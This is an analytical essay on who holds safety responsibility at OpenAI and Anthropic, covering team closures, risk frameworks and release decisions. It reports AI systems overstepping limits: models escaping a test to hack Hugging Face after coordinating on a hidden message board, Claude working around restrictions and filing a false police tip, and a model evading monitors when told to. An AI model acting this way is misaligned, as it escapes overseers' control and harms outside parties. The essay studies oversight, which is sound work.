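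The drawback is that the specialist may then report to the head of product, who sets their pay and wants to launch. The specialist may also lose touch with other specialists who could tell them whether a test result is unusual. Microsoft avoids some of this by combining champions in product teams with a central office, although a champion who disagrees with their own manager still needs the office to back them.

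Companies could test whether moving specialists into product teams works or mainly silences them, using records that many companies already keep. For each launch, they would need to know when a specialist first saw the test results, what changes the specialist requested, and whether the team made them or delayed the launch. If the move works, specialists' requests should come earlier and lead to more changes, and serious test results should still delay launches. If it mainly silences specialists, their requests should be smaller and fewer of their disputes should reach senior executives.

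Fewer disputes could also mean that products had improved. To tell the difference, a company could give central and embedded reviewers the same test reports, containing some known flaws, and compare how many of the flaws each group found and reported to someone outside the product team. It could also move specialists into some product groups a year before others and compare the groups in the meantime. Simple before-and-after figures would be misleading, because Google and Meta moved their specialists while rushing to release generative AI. Microsoft could start by publishing how many of its nearly 2,500 annual reviews delayed a launch, and who made the decision each time.

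## OpenAI's safety posts, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was slowing work on a new model because the model might be too good at breaking into computer networks. A few weeks earlier, it had moved its safety teams under a research executive. Since 2023 the company has closed three specialist teams, and it disputes a report that it closed a fourth. OpenAI is therefore a useful case for studying whether moving or closing a safety post changes what a company builds and releases.

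### Three teams with no say over releases

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to find ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the company's computing power. The team did research and had no formal power over releases. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

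Fortune (2024) reported that the Superalignment team's remaining members joined other research groups. John Schulman, another co-founder, took charge of alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended, but left for the rival developer Anthropic three months later. People familiar with the team told Fortune that the team never received the computing power it was promised. Unlike an airline's accountable executive, Sutskever and Leike had to request computing power from a company that also wanted it for products.

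Miles Brundage led a second team, AGI Readiness, which advised OpenAI on whether it and the wider world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. When he resigned in October 2024, he wrote that neither was ready. OpenAI closed the team and moved its economists under the chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. The other members moved to various teams, and Brundage arranged to pass some projects to Mission Alignment, a new team under Joshua Achiam.

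OpenAI had created Mission Alignment a month earlier to keep its work in line with its stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. The team did not take over Superalignment's technical research, although The Next Web calls it Superalignment's successor. OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026, after 16 months, and gave Achiam the new title of chief futurist. By August he had left the company too, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. Some of Brundage's projects had therefore twice lost the team responsible for them in less than two years, and outsiders cannot easily tell who owns them now.

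Closing the three teams took away people whose main job was to raise questions that nobody had to answer to meet a launch schedule. None of the teams could approve or stop a release.

### The heads of Preparedness

The Preparedness team worked closer to releases. OpenAI set it up in October 2023 to measure whether its models could contribute to catastrophes such as biological attacks. Two months later, the first version of the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023) tied limits on developing and releasing a model to its measured level of risk. It also created a Safety Advisory Group to oversee the process. The head of Preparedness could influence decisions by running tests that could trigger a limit, but had no right to make those decisions.

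| Period | Head of Preparedness | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Madry | Moved to research on AI reasoning |
| July 2024 to spring 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, at first with Lilian Weng | Moved to healthcare work |
| Spring 2025 to February 2026 | No publicly named head | The Safety Advisory Group oversaw the framework |
| February to July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | Moved to work on self-improving AI |

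The post had a publicly named holder for about 23 of its first 33 months, and nobody held it for much longer than nine months. OpenAI confirmed in April 2025 that Quiñonero Candela had stepped down some weeks earlier. It said the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, now handled preparedness governance.

OpenAI kept using the framework while the post was vacant. In June 2025 it announced extra safeguards because its models were approaching a biological risk threshold, and the next month it released the first product that it treated as having crossed it. The process could evidently run without a head of Preparedness, though perhaps with less scrutiny. OpenAI still wanted to fill the post, and that December Fortune (2025) reported that it was advertising a salary of about $550,000. As with bank risk chiefs, the salary doesn't show which decisions the holder can block. OpenAI hired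 Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026.

### From a test result to a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the version OpenAI used for the thresholds it applied in August 2026, covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. It addresses harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model with Critical capability also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

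In the launch example, staff would put the ambiguous hacking result into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from several parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deeper study, which could include the ten-day rerun. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report on how the harm might happen, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them.

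The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes the final decision, accepts the remaining risk and provides the resources for safety work. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster" a launch by delaying its advice.

Leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. An adviser who objects too often may not get a second term. The experiments on delegation raised the same concern.

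It isn't publicly clear who chairs the group now. Agarwal chaired it in April 2025, but the role is supposed to rotate, and she left OpenAI in July 2026, according to Axios. The framework does not name the chair, and neither do the four posts OpenAI published about its new model between August 7 and September 3, 2026.

On paper, OpenAI assigns accountability more clearly than Google or Meta. One person at OpenAI accepts the risk, while groups share the decision at the other two companies. But OpenAI commits only to publishing its reasons for a major release, not to saying whether Altman or a designee made the decision, so outsiders might not know whom to hold accountable.

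The last part of the chain is the board's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI created in May 2024 with Altman as a member. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reported that Altman left that September, when the committee became independent and gained wider powers. Fortune (2025) describes it as a four-person panel, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, with the authority to halt a release. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever halted one. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has since joined. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose board runs the committee, says the committee oversees safety across all of OpenAI.

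The committee's directors also have some legal protection from commercial pressure. When California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure its business in 2025, they obtained 20 concessions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). One requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission in decisions about safety and security.

However, the framework doesn't require the committee to approve each release. The committee can see how the process works, request reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse a decision. In the launch example, the board could hold the model for ten days if Kolter heard about the test in time. If he heard about it a week after the launch, OpenAI could withdraw the model but could not undo what people had done with it.

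The head of Preparedness has no part in this chain. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It gives the head of Preparedness no role in release decisions, but lists the heads of Preparedness and Safety Systems among seven people or groups who may propose changes to the framework. It makes two legal entities responsible for compliance, OpenAI OpCo in the United States and OpenAI Ireland in the EU, rather than a named executive.

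### Safety moves into research

In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led Safety Systems since 2024, was leaving. His work had included alignment and testing for dangerous capabilities. Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems while OpenAI looked for a permanent one. The Next Web, relaying a report in Wired, says OpenAI had now put its safety organisation under a research leader for the second time in less than two years.

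Chen wrote that safety needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside research is less independent and has less power to delay a product. Glaese, who now has a dual role, can probably stop a dangerous training run faster than an outside adviser could because the researchers work for her, but stopping it delays her own research.

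Heidecke left during a wider turnover of executives. Axios reports that OpenAI also lost its head of ethics, chief revenue officer and former chief operating officer that summer, as it prepared to go public. A source told Axios that people saw the departures as an overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. Because many of those who left had commercial jobs, the turnover is weak evidence that OpenAI was singling out safety.

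### Whether Preparedness still exists

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and added OpenAI's denial.

| Question | Financial Times report, as relayed | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Does the team still exist? | No | Yes |
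| Who handles biological and cyber risks? | Senior staff in existing teams, divided by subject | Separate research leaders for each area |
| Whom do they report to? | No single person named | Saachi Jain, "our head of safety" |

Both sides agree that OpenAI divides the work by subject and gives each subject to a senior person. Nobody appears to have lost a job in the change. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI and now studies the implications of AI that improves itself, which is only part of his former job. In its reply, as quoted by The Next Web, OpenAI also mentions a leader for AI self-improvement but doesn't mention a successor to Scandinaro.

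They disagree about whether these people still form a team, which partly depends on what "team" means. Specialists can sit in different groups, report to Jain and still call themselves Preparedness. It would be more useful to know whether the specialists still write one assessment of each model together, and whether anyone other than Jain has time to read all their results. Jain was also running Safety Systems, a large job in itself.

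The framework has the Safety Advisory Group find whether a model has reached a critical threshold, and leaves the final decision to the chief executive or a designee. This doesn't support The Next Web's argument that a named team used to own that call. If OpenAI did close the team, it took away no formal power to stop a release. OpenAI was spending more on safeguards at the time, so the closure doesn't look like the quiet removal of an expensive function either. OpenAI more likely lost a senior person who knew about every kind of severe risk and had no other large job.

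### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, along with four services OpenAI has not named. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Fortune (2026). Another was an unreleased model that OpenAI later deactivated. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the AI agents had worked together for months before the hack, leaving each other notes on a message board that OpenAI's employees didn't know about.

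OpenAI had warned in its April 2025 framework that a model skilled at hacking might get past the company's own sandboxes (isolated test environments) and monitoring, which would undermine OpenAI's ability to control every other risk. But *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring had focused on the work it considered most dangerous and had not covered every training run and test in which models could use tools. The post doesn't say who decided what to leave out.

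That decision matters more for accountability than the breach itself. Under Britain's senior managers regime, a regulator would look up who was responsible for the test environment and ask what that person had done to secure it. At OpenAI, responsibility could lie with the head of security, Heidecke, Scandinaro or the researchers who ran the test. Neither The Next Web nor Axios reports that anyone left because of the breach.

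OpenAI's new rules are more specific about who must act. When the monitoring system finds that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams together. If they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Whoever wants to continue therefore has the burden of proof, unlike in the launch example, where someone has to argue for a delay.

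Alerting three teams at once could also lead to the shirking that Sagan described among guards, because each team may assume that another is about to order the pause. OpenAI could avoid this by making the pause automatic after 30 minutes or by naming one person on each shift to order it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the pause as immediate, but OpenAI's account leaves the decision to the teams.

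### Slowing Astra

OpenAI says that Astra, the model it slowed in August, took no part in the breach. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced on August 7 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused the work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

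By then the breach had disrupted other work. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. It delayed its largest planned run until August 28. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. According to Forlini, this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety.

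OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed the Critical rating. In tests led by experts, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on the user's computer. OpenAI judged that its safeguards were now good enough for release, with the most advanced hacking abilities limited at first to a small group of testers. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after announcing the slowdown. OpenAI had not published a launch date beforehand, so outsiders can't tell how long the slowdown delayed the release.

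It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The 2025 framework calls for a halt to development of a model with Critical cyber capability until the company has specified safeguards for that level. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it was still preparing the new version in mid-August. It therefore wrote the requirements for Astra while the model was awaiting clearance, and let work continue wherever it judged that they were met. If those requirements count as the specification the framework requires, OpenAI kept its commitment. On a stricter reading, all development should have stopped until the company had a finished standard.

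Setting the requirements this way also made it less clear who owned a risk and who was supposed to challenge the owners. Glaese told reporters that OpenAI had "put in place requirements and expectations for safe development", according to eWeek. If she approved the requirements, she was setting a standard for research that she also managed. The Safety Advisory Group or the board committee could have provided an independent check, but neither appears in OpenAI's four posts.

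The posts also don't name who slowed Astra or who approved its release. Under the framework, both decisions belonged to Altman or his designee. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained the pause to reporters, and Glaese later briefed them on the Critical rating, but explaining a decision publicly doesn't make someone accountable for it. Politis' *OpenAI's New Astra Model Triggers Tougher Safety Measures*, which relays Reuters, describes Glaese as the vice president overseeing safety work.

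### Earlier influence or a missing overview

The slowdown gives Chen's argument some support, because safety staff, or at least safety requirements, affected a model early. OpenAI restricted Astra during development and moved safety and alignment work into the new secure environments before other research. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra also had to pass an alignment test before employees could use it.

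But the reorganisation may not have been the reason. The framework already required OpenAI to act on a Critical rating, whoever ran the safety teams. After the breach, Pachocki, Glaese and Altman all had strong reasons to be careful, and the White House knew about the delay. Reporting lines matter most when research leaders want to continue and safety staff want to stop, and no public evidence of such a disagreement over Astra exists.

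The slowdown also does little to test the critics' fear that nobody now sees all the risks together. Astra's rating concerned cybersecurity, which has its own leader under the new arrangement, and a specialist can recognise a dangerous hacking result without knowing biology. The Hugging Face breach would have been a better test, because it combined hacking with secret cooperation between agents and gaps in monitoring. Under the old arrangement, several leaders could each have seen only part of it.

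The decision to release Astra required someone to combine different kinds of evidence. OpenAI reported that Astra respected security limits much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of the test that led to the breach, without the usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of attempts, while Astra never did. But Astra was also better at controlling what its written reasoning revealed, and when researchers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Those monitors are among the safeguards OpenAI relies on to contain a model with Critical hacking skills.

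OpenAI published the reassuring and the worrying results on the same page, so someone had combined them. That counts against the strongest version of the critics' claim, but it doesn't show that this person could have stopped the launch, or that whoever approved it had weighed the monitoring problem carefully. OpenAI could answer much of both questions by publishing the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation on Astra and naming whoever accepted the remaining risk. The framework already commits the company to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning, and lets employees request a summary of its recommendations.

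### What the dates cannot show

According to the Financial Times, OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team about a week before it slowed Astra. The timing doesn't show that the reorganisation led to the slowdown, because the thresholds dated from April 2025 and people who had worked on Preparedness may well have designed or run the tests. It also doesn't show that the team was unnecessary, because its tests and its analysis of possible attacks would remain useful for some time, and any harm from closing it would appear only as they went out of date.

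The breach can't be blamed on the reorganisation, because the agents had been cooperating for months beforehand. For much of that time, OpenAI probably had separate heads of Preparedness and Safety Systems, yet the agents' message board went unnoticed. The earlier structure may not have been at fault either, since monitoring test environments might have been the job of the security or research teams. eWeek notes that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models gained access to real organisations during tests. Companies with different safety posts had similar failures, so the cause may be how developers test agents more than who reports to whom.

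Heidecke's departure is just as hard to interpret. The Next Web reports in one sentence that the restructuring came before his exit and in another that it came after. He may have left because he disliked the new structure, or OpenAI may have adopted it because he was leaving.

OpenAI also reorganises so often that an incident would probably fall shortly before or after a reorganisation even if the two were unrelated. Between May 2024 and July 2026 it closed three teams, moved three heads of Preparedness to other work and put safety under research. About two-thirds of the days in that period fall within two months of at least one of those seven changes.

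OpenAI kept disclosing incidents involving its agents through October. For judging the new structure, the date an agent acted matters more than the date OpenAI disclosed it, because incidents from before July happened under the old structure. Incidents that began later would support Chen if early warnings reached someone who could pause the work and that person paused it faster than before. They would support the critics if the leaders for cyber risk, alignment and monitoring each had part of the warning and nobody combined the parts in time.

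## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic has kept the same risk post, the Responsible Scaling Officer, since 2023, while OpenAI has repeatedly moved or replaced its heads of Preparedness. The officer carries out Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version of the policy, from September 2023, promised to appoint an officer, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. Anthropic has since revised the policy eight times and dropped its most demanding promise, to stop development if safeguards fell behind. The post therefore shows what risk officers can still do when the policy they carry out keeps changing.

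### Six duties

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on December 2. It gives the officer six duties:

- approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments
- deciding how to interpret and apply the policy
- overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources
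- reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy
- receiving and handling reports that someone may have broken the policy
- proposing changes to the policy

The officer's first duty is to decide with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether Anthropic's Risk Reports are adequate and which development or deployment plans can go ahead. Most risk officers lack this power. Anthropic publishes the reports every three to six months, covering the dangers its models pose and the safeguards against them. Specialists draft each report and colleagues criticise it before Amodei and the officer decide. Under the three lines scheme, an officer would normally only challenge such a decision. Amodei appears to need the officer's agreement, whereas OpenAI's chief executive can make the decision alone.

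The policy doesn't cover what happens if Amodei and the officer disagree, who appoints the officer, how long the appointment lasts or who can end it. If Amodei could replace an officer who refused to approve a launch, the refusal would be a much weaker check on him.

In the launch example, the handling of the ambiguous hacking test would depend heavily on the officer's power to interpret the policy. The policy sets four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns models that could carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research. None specifically covers hacking. The officer could still treat the test as relevant, since the policy allows Anthropic to assess other threats, and withhold approval until the ten-day rerun is finished. Or the officer could conclude that the launch falls outside the policy and leave the decision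 to someone else. The detailed approval procedure also applies only to Risk Reports, so between reports the officer's veto depends on how the policy's word "relevant" is interpreted.

### Who checks the officer

Employees who suspect a breach of the policy can report it, anonymously or not, to the officer or to at least one executive who does not work under the officer. A report about the officer must go to at least one board member. The policy doesn't require that director to be independent of management, and Amodei sits on the board. The policy has no similar rule for reports about the chief executive, who shares the officer's most important decisions.

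The board also receives quarterly updates on all reports of possible breaches, including those Anthropic could not substantiate. This should help directors notice an officer who dismisses too many reports. Anthropic must tell the board promptly about a substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created and whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, has more power than the other outside checks. It can generally elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public. According to Anthropic's history of the policy, the Trust has also been able, since April 2026, to demand an external review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses.

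Anthropic may argue that a dangerous model adds little danger because competitors' models are just as dangerous. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the officer and chief executive lose the final say, and the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. This safeguard is valuable because every developer could make the same argument at once. But someone has to judge whether the argument played a major role, and the officer is responsible for interpreting the policy.

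The Trust is less independent than its formal powers suggest. Anthropic's seven founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter often criticises AI developers, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He considers it a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Tino Cuéllar, who became a trustee in January 2026, has since stepped down to join Anthropic. A trustee who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to go easy on it, though one such move doesn't show that trustees do.

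External reviews usually come too late to stop a launch. Anthropic sends reviewers a Risk Report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and by then Amodei and the officer have approved it. It then asks for public comments within 30 days. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed one section of the August 2026 Risk Report and published its findings twelve weeks after the report came out. A review like this can influence the next decision, but it can't make the product team wait ten days for a test.

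About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The policy limits this review to procedure, so the reviewer could catch a late evaluation but would have no reason to question a reckless launch that the right people approved on time.

### From McCandlish to Kaplan

Sam McCandlish held the post until October 2024, when Jared Kaplan took over. Both are co-founders who combined the post with a senior technical job. McCandlish was chief technology officer and kept that title after the handover. Kaplan was already chief science officer by December 2023, when he submitted a statement on AI risk to the US Senate (Kaplan (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*).

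Kaplan is probably still the officer. Anthropic promises in its policy to keep the post, but version 3.4 doesn't name the person who holds it. The changelog records no new officer since 2024, but this is poor evidence that Kaplan has stayed, because it doesn't record the handover from McCandlish either. A British bank, by contrast, would have to tell its regulators who was responsible.

When one person is both chief science officer and Responsible Scaling Officer, it can be hard to tell which post carries the authority. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* names the chief science officer, instead of the Responsible Scaling Officer, among the people and bodies that could veto major advances. The mix-up has no practical effect while Kaplan holds both posts. If he gave up the risk post but remained in charge of science, colleagues might still take difficult questions to Kaplan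 instead of his successor.

### Judging his own research

The best argument for Kaplan's dual role is that he understands the research. A chief science officer can learn what a new model might do while researchers are still training it, and can judge an ambiguous test without relying on the product team's explanation. Researchers would also find it hard to dismiss him as an outsider, and unlike university diversity chiefs, he is close to the decisions he has to influence.

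As a co-founder, he also belongs to the group that controls the founders' special share, so he would be harder for Amodei to ignore or remove than an executive hired for the job. The bank studies offer some support for giving the post to someone senior.

The main objection is that Kaplan has to judge a programme he helps to lead. Mowshowitz reads the share-offering document as making "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, Anthropic's core business plan. The policy treats rapid progress of this kind as a reason for stronger safeguards. The same result can therefore be a success for Kaplan as chief science officer and a warning to him as Responsible Scaling Officer. Bank risk chiefs who wanted to raise returns faced a similar conflict.

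Kaplan's approval may also add less protection than a second person's approval normally would. He and Amodei co-founded the company and base their decision on the same Risk Report, so they may well make the same mistakes. An officer from outside would be more likely to disagree with Amodei, but might understand the research less well and be easier to overrule.

### What the officer visibly did

Five episodes since 2024 show how Anthropic makes decisions about risk. In each, the public account credits Amodei or the company as a whole.

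| Episode | Who decided | Who announced it | Officer's visible part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing shortfalls, October 2024 | No person named | Anthropic | None |
| Policy rewrite, February 2026 | Under the policy's rules, the board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer | Anthropic | None in the announcement |
| Unintended model actions, October 2026 | No person named for the response | Anthropic | None |
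| Research threshold met, November 2026 | Anthropic, with no person named | Anthropic, in a filing for investors | None |
| Releases paused and training delayed, November 2026 | Anthropic, with no approval procedure described in news reports | Amodei | None in news reports |

Kaplan may have argued for some of these decisions in private or approved them in writing, but outsiders can't hold him accountable for them without knowing whether he took part.

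### The shortfalls of 2024

In October 2024, Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy. It had missed a three-month deadline for finishing its latest evaluations by three days. It had also changed its tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which was ambiguous about whether this required an update. In one area, it had not designed tests to provide the safety margin that the policy mentioned. Some evaluations had left out basic ways of getting a model to perform at its best, such as letting it try a task several times and keeping the best answer.

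Anthropic judged that all of these shortfalls posed minimal risk. The missing techniques are more worrying than the three-day delay because, without them, a model can perform below its ability in a test and look safer than it is.

Anthropic resolved several of the problems by changing the rules. It extended the interval between evaluations to six months and dropped the numerical safety margin. It had good reasons, since the shorter interval had forced staff to rush. But the officer both proposes changes to the policy and oversees compliance with it, so he can help relax a rule that the company has just failed to meet. The board must approve any change, and Anthropic publishes it.

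McCandlish left the post at about the same time, but in its account Anthropic doesn't connect his departure to the shortfalls or name anyone responsible for them. Naming no one may be reasonable for a three-day delay, but it set no precedent for handling a more serious failure.

### The end of the promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. The officer could therefore argue for stopping a model simply by pointing out that a safeguard was missing.

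Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic (2026) said it made the change because tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, American politics had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. As an example of the last problem, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND that found the highest standard of security for a model's weights was not yet possible. (The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.) Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

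Dropping a promise that nobody could keep is more honest than quietly redefining it. But the change weakened the officer's argument, because he now has to persuade Amodei that a model's benefits don't justify its risks. Reasonable people can disagree about that much more easily than about whether a safeguard exists. Mowshowitz objected that little in the new policy seems likely to constrain Anthropic, so outsiders mainly have to trust the company, but he counted the veto points among the commitments that mattered most.

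Anthropic still promises to delay a model that passes the automated research threshold if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a similar model and it cannot yet make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong protections and its own are weaker. In April 2026 it clarified that it could pause in other circumstances too, which lets the officer ask for a delay but does not require anyone to grant it.

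If Anthropic followed its own rules, Kaplan and Amodei proposed the rewrite to the board together. Kaplan, the Responsible Scaling Officer, would therefore have helped remove the rule that gave his post most of its power. Anthropic explained its reasoning at length in the announcement but did not mention him. He kept his title while his work changed, as happened to finance chiefs when their job shifted from bookkeeping to the share price.

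### A threshold that moved

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which the company admitted had been hard to define. One way to reach the threshold is for AI's capabilities to improve, or for Anthropic to expect them to improve, twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Version 3.4 clarified that the threshold is not met if progress is steady or slowing overall, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools.

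Version 3.4 took effect one week before the cut-off date for the August Risk Report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was responsible for much of the acceleration. The policy uses a broader measure of progress and a different baseline, so this estimate alone doesn't settle whether the threshold has been crossed.

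Five days after METR's review, Anthropic told investors that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and on models it expected to build. A document published with Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before Anthropic's statement to investors, said that this model probably hadn't met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements could be true.

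The distinction affects the checks on Anthropic. External review is compulsory if a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold and the report leaves out important information. It is less clear whether that rule applies to current models when the threshold is met because of future ones. The officer interprets the policy, so Kaplan could decide whether outsiders must review an assessment he has already approved. The Trust could still demand a review if he decided that one wasn't required.

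The officer therefore helps to write the threshold, judge whether Anthropic has met it and decide what follows. Kaplan also helps to lead the research that the threshold measures. There is no evidence that he delayed the finding for commercial reasons. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to private data, published its changes to the definition and declared the threshold met just before selling shares, when an alarming statement could have been costly. But METR, which had less reason than Kaplan to prefer a later date, thought the models might have crossed the threshold months earlier.

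### Filters and false tips

The August Risk Report also disclosed that Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its existing filters that block help with biological weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The policy allows some exemptions for trusted users, so the missing filters weren't necessarily a breach. But overseeing the safeguards is one of the officer's main duties, and either someone approved running without the filters or nobody responsible noticed for most of a year.

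Amodei and the officer must approve every Risk Report, so Kaplan probably also approved the decision to disclose the problem. Mowshowitz, who had doubted that the reports would be useful, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this one revealed a lot that Anthropic did not have to publish. The candor of these reports may reflect the officer's influence, if anything does, although Amodei and the people who draft them could deserve as much credit.

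In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described cases where Claude had acted on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported that in July one model had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Detecting and reporting this took about two months, a delay the police called unacceptable. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

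The officer's duties do not clearly cover these incidents. Giving a model internet access during a test may not count as a development or deployment decision that needs his approval. The board's quarterly updates cover reports that people broke the policy, but a model can misbehave without anyone breaking it. Kaplan may have ordered the suspension, or the head of security or research may have. A company can have a risk officer with a veto over launches and still leave it unclear who must make its test environments safe.

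### The pause in November

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced two delays. Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It had also postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei denied that a specific security incident or concern had prompted the postponement, according to ABC News.

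The delays came with a transfer of staff. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying he had moved dozens of technical employees indefinitely into alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with more than 100 others to follow. The officer's six duties include making sure that safety work has enough resources, but Amodei announced the transfer, and the reports by Nolan, ABC News and Axios don't mention the officer.

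The decision is evidence against what some of Anthropic's critics had said. In October, Mowshowitz took the share-offering document to mean that Anthropic wouldn't slow down unless its competitors did too. A month later, Anthropic delayed a model without waiting for them. The delay supports his other view, that the document understated the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Amodei considers a six-week delay a substantial sacrifice because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

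Anthropic's reasons for the decision are harder to judge. Twelve days earlier, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) had announced that the organisation was joining scientists, lawyers and technology leaders in a public statement against the company. Nolan reports that several well-known safety researchers had recently broken with Anthropic and that more than 100 people had protested outside its offices. This pressure may have influenced the decision, or Amodei may have been carrying out the plan for slower development that he published in September. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, so investors did not seem to mind, though other news may have contributed to the rise.

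None of the policy's remaining promises clearly required the delay. One of them depends on Anthropic having a clear lead, which would be hard to show if the leading companies are only a few months apart, as Amodei believes. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he also announced a trial rule that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes such measures as first steps that the company hopes to formalise. Two days later, version 3.4 was still the current policy. Until Anthropic adds the waiting period to the policy, enforcing it isn't clearly part of the officer's job, and Amodei may be able to end it as easily as he announced it.

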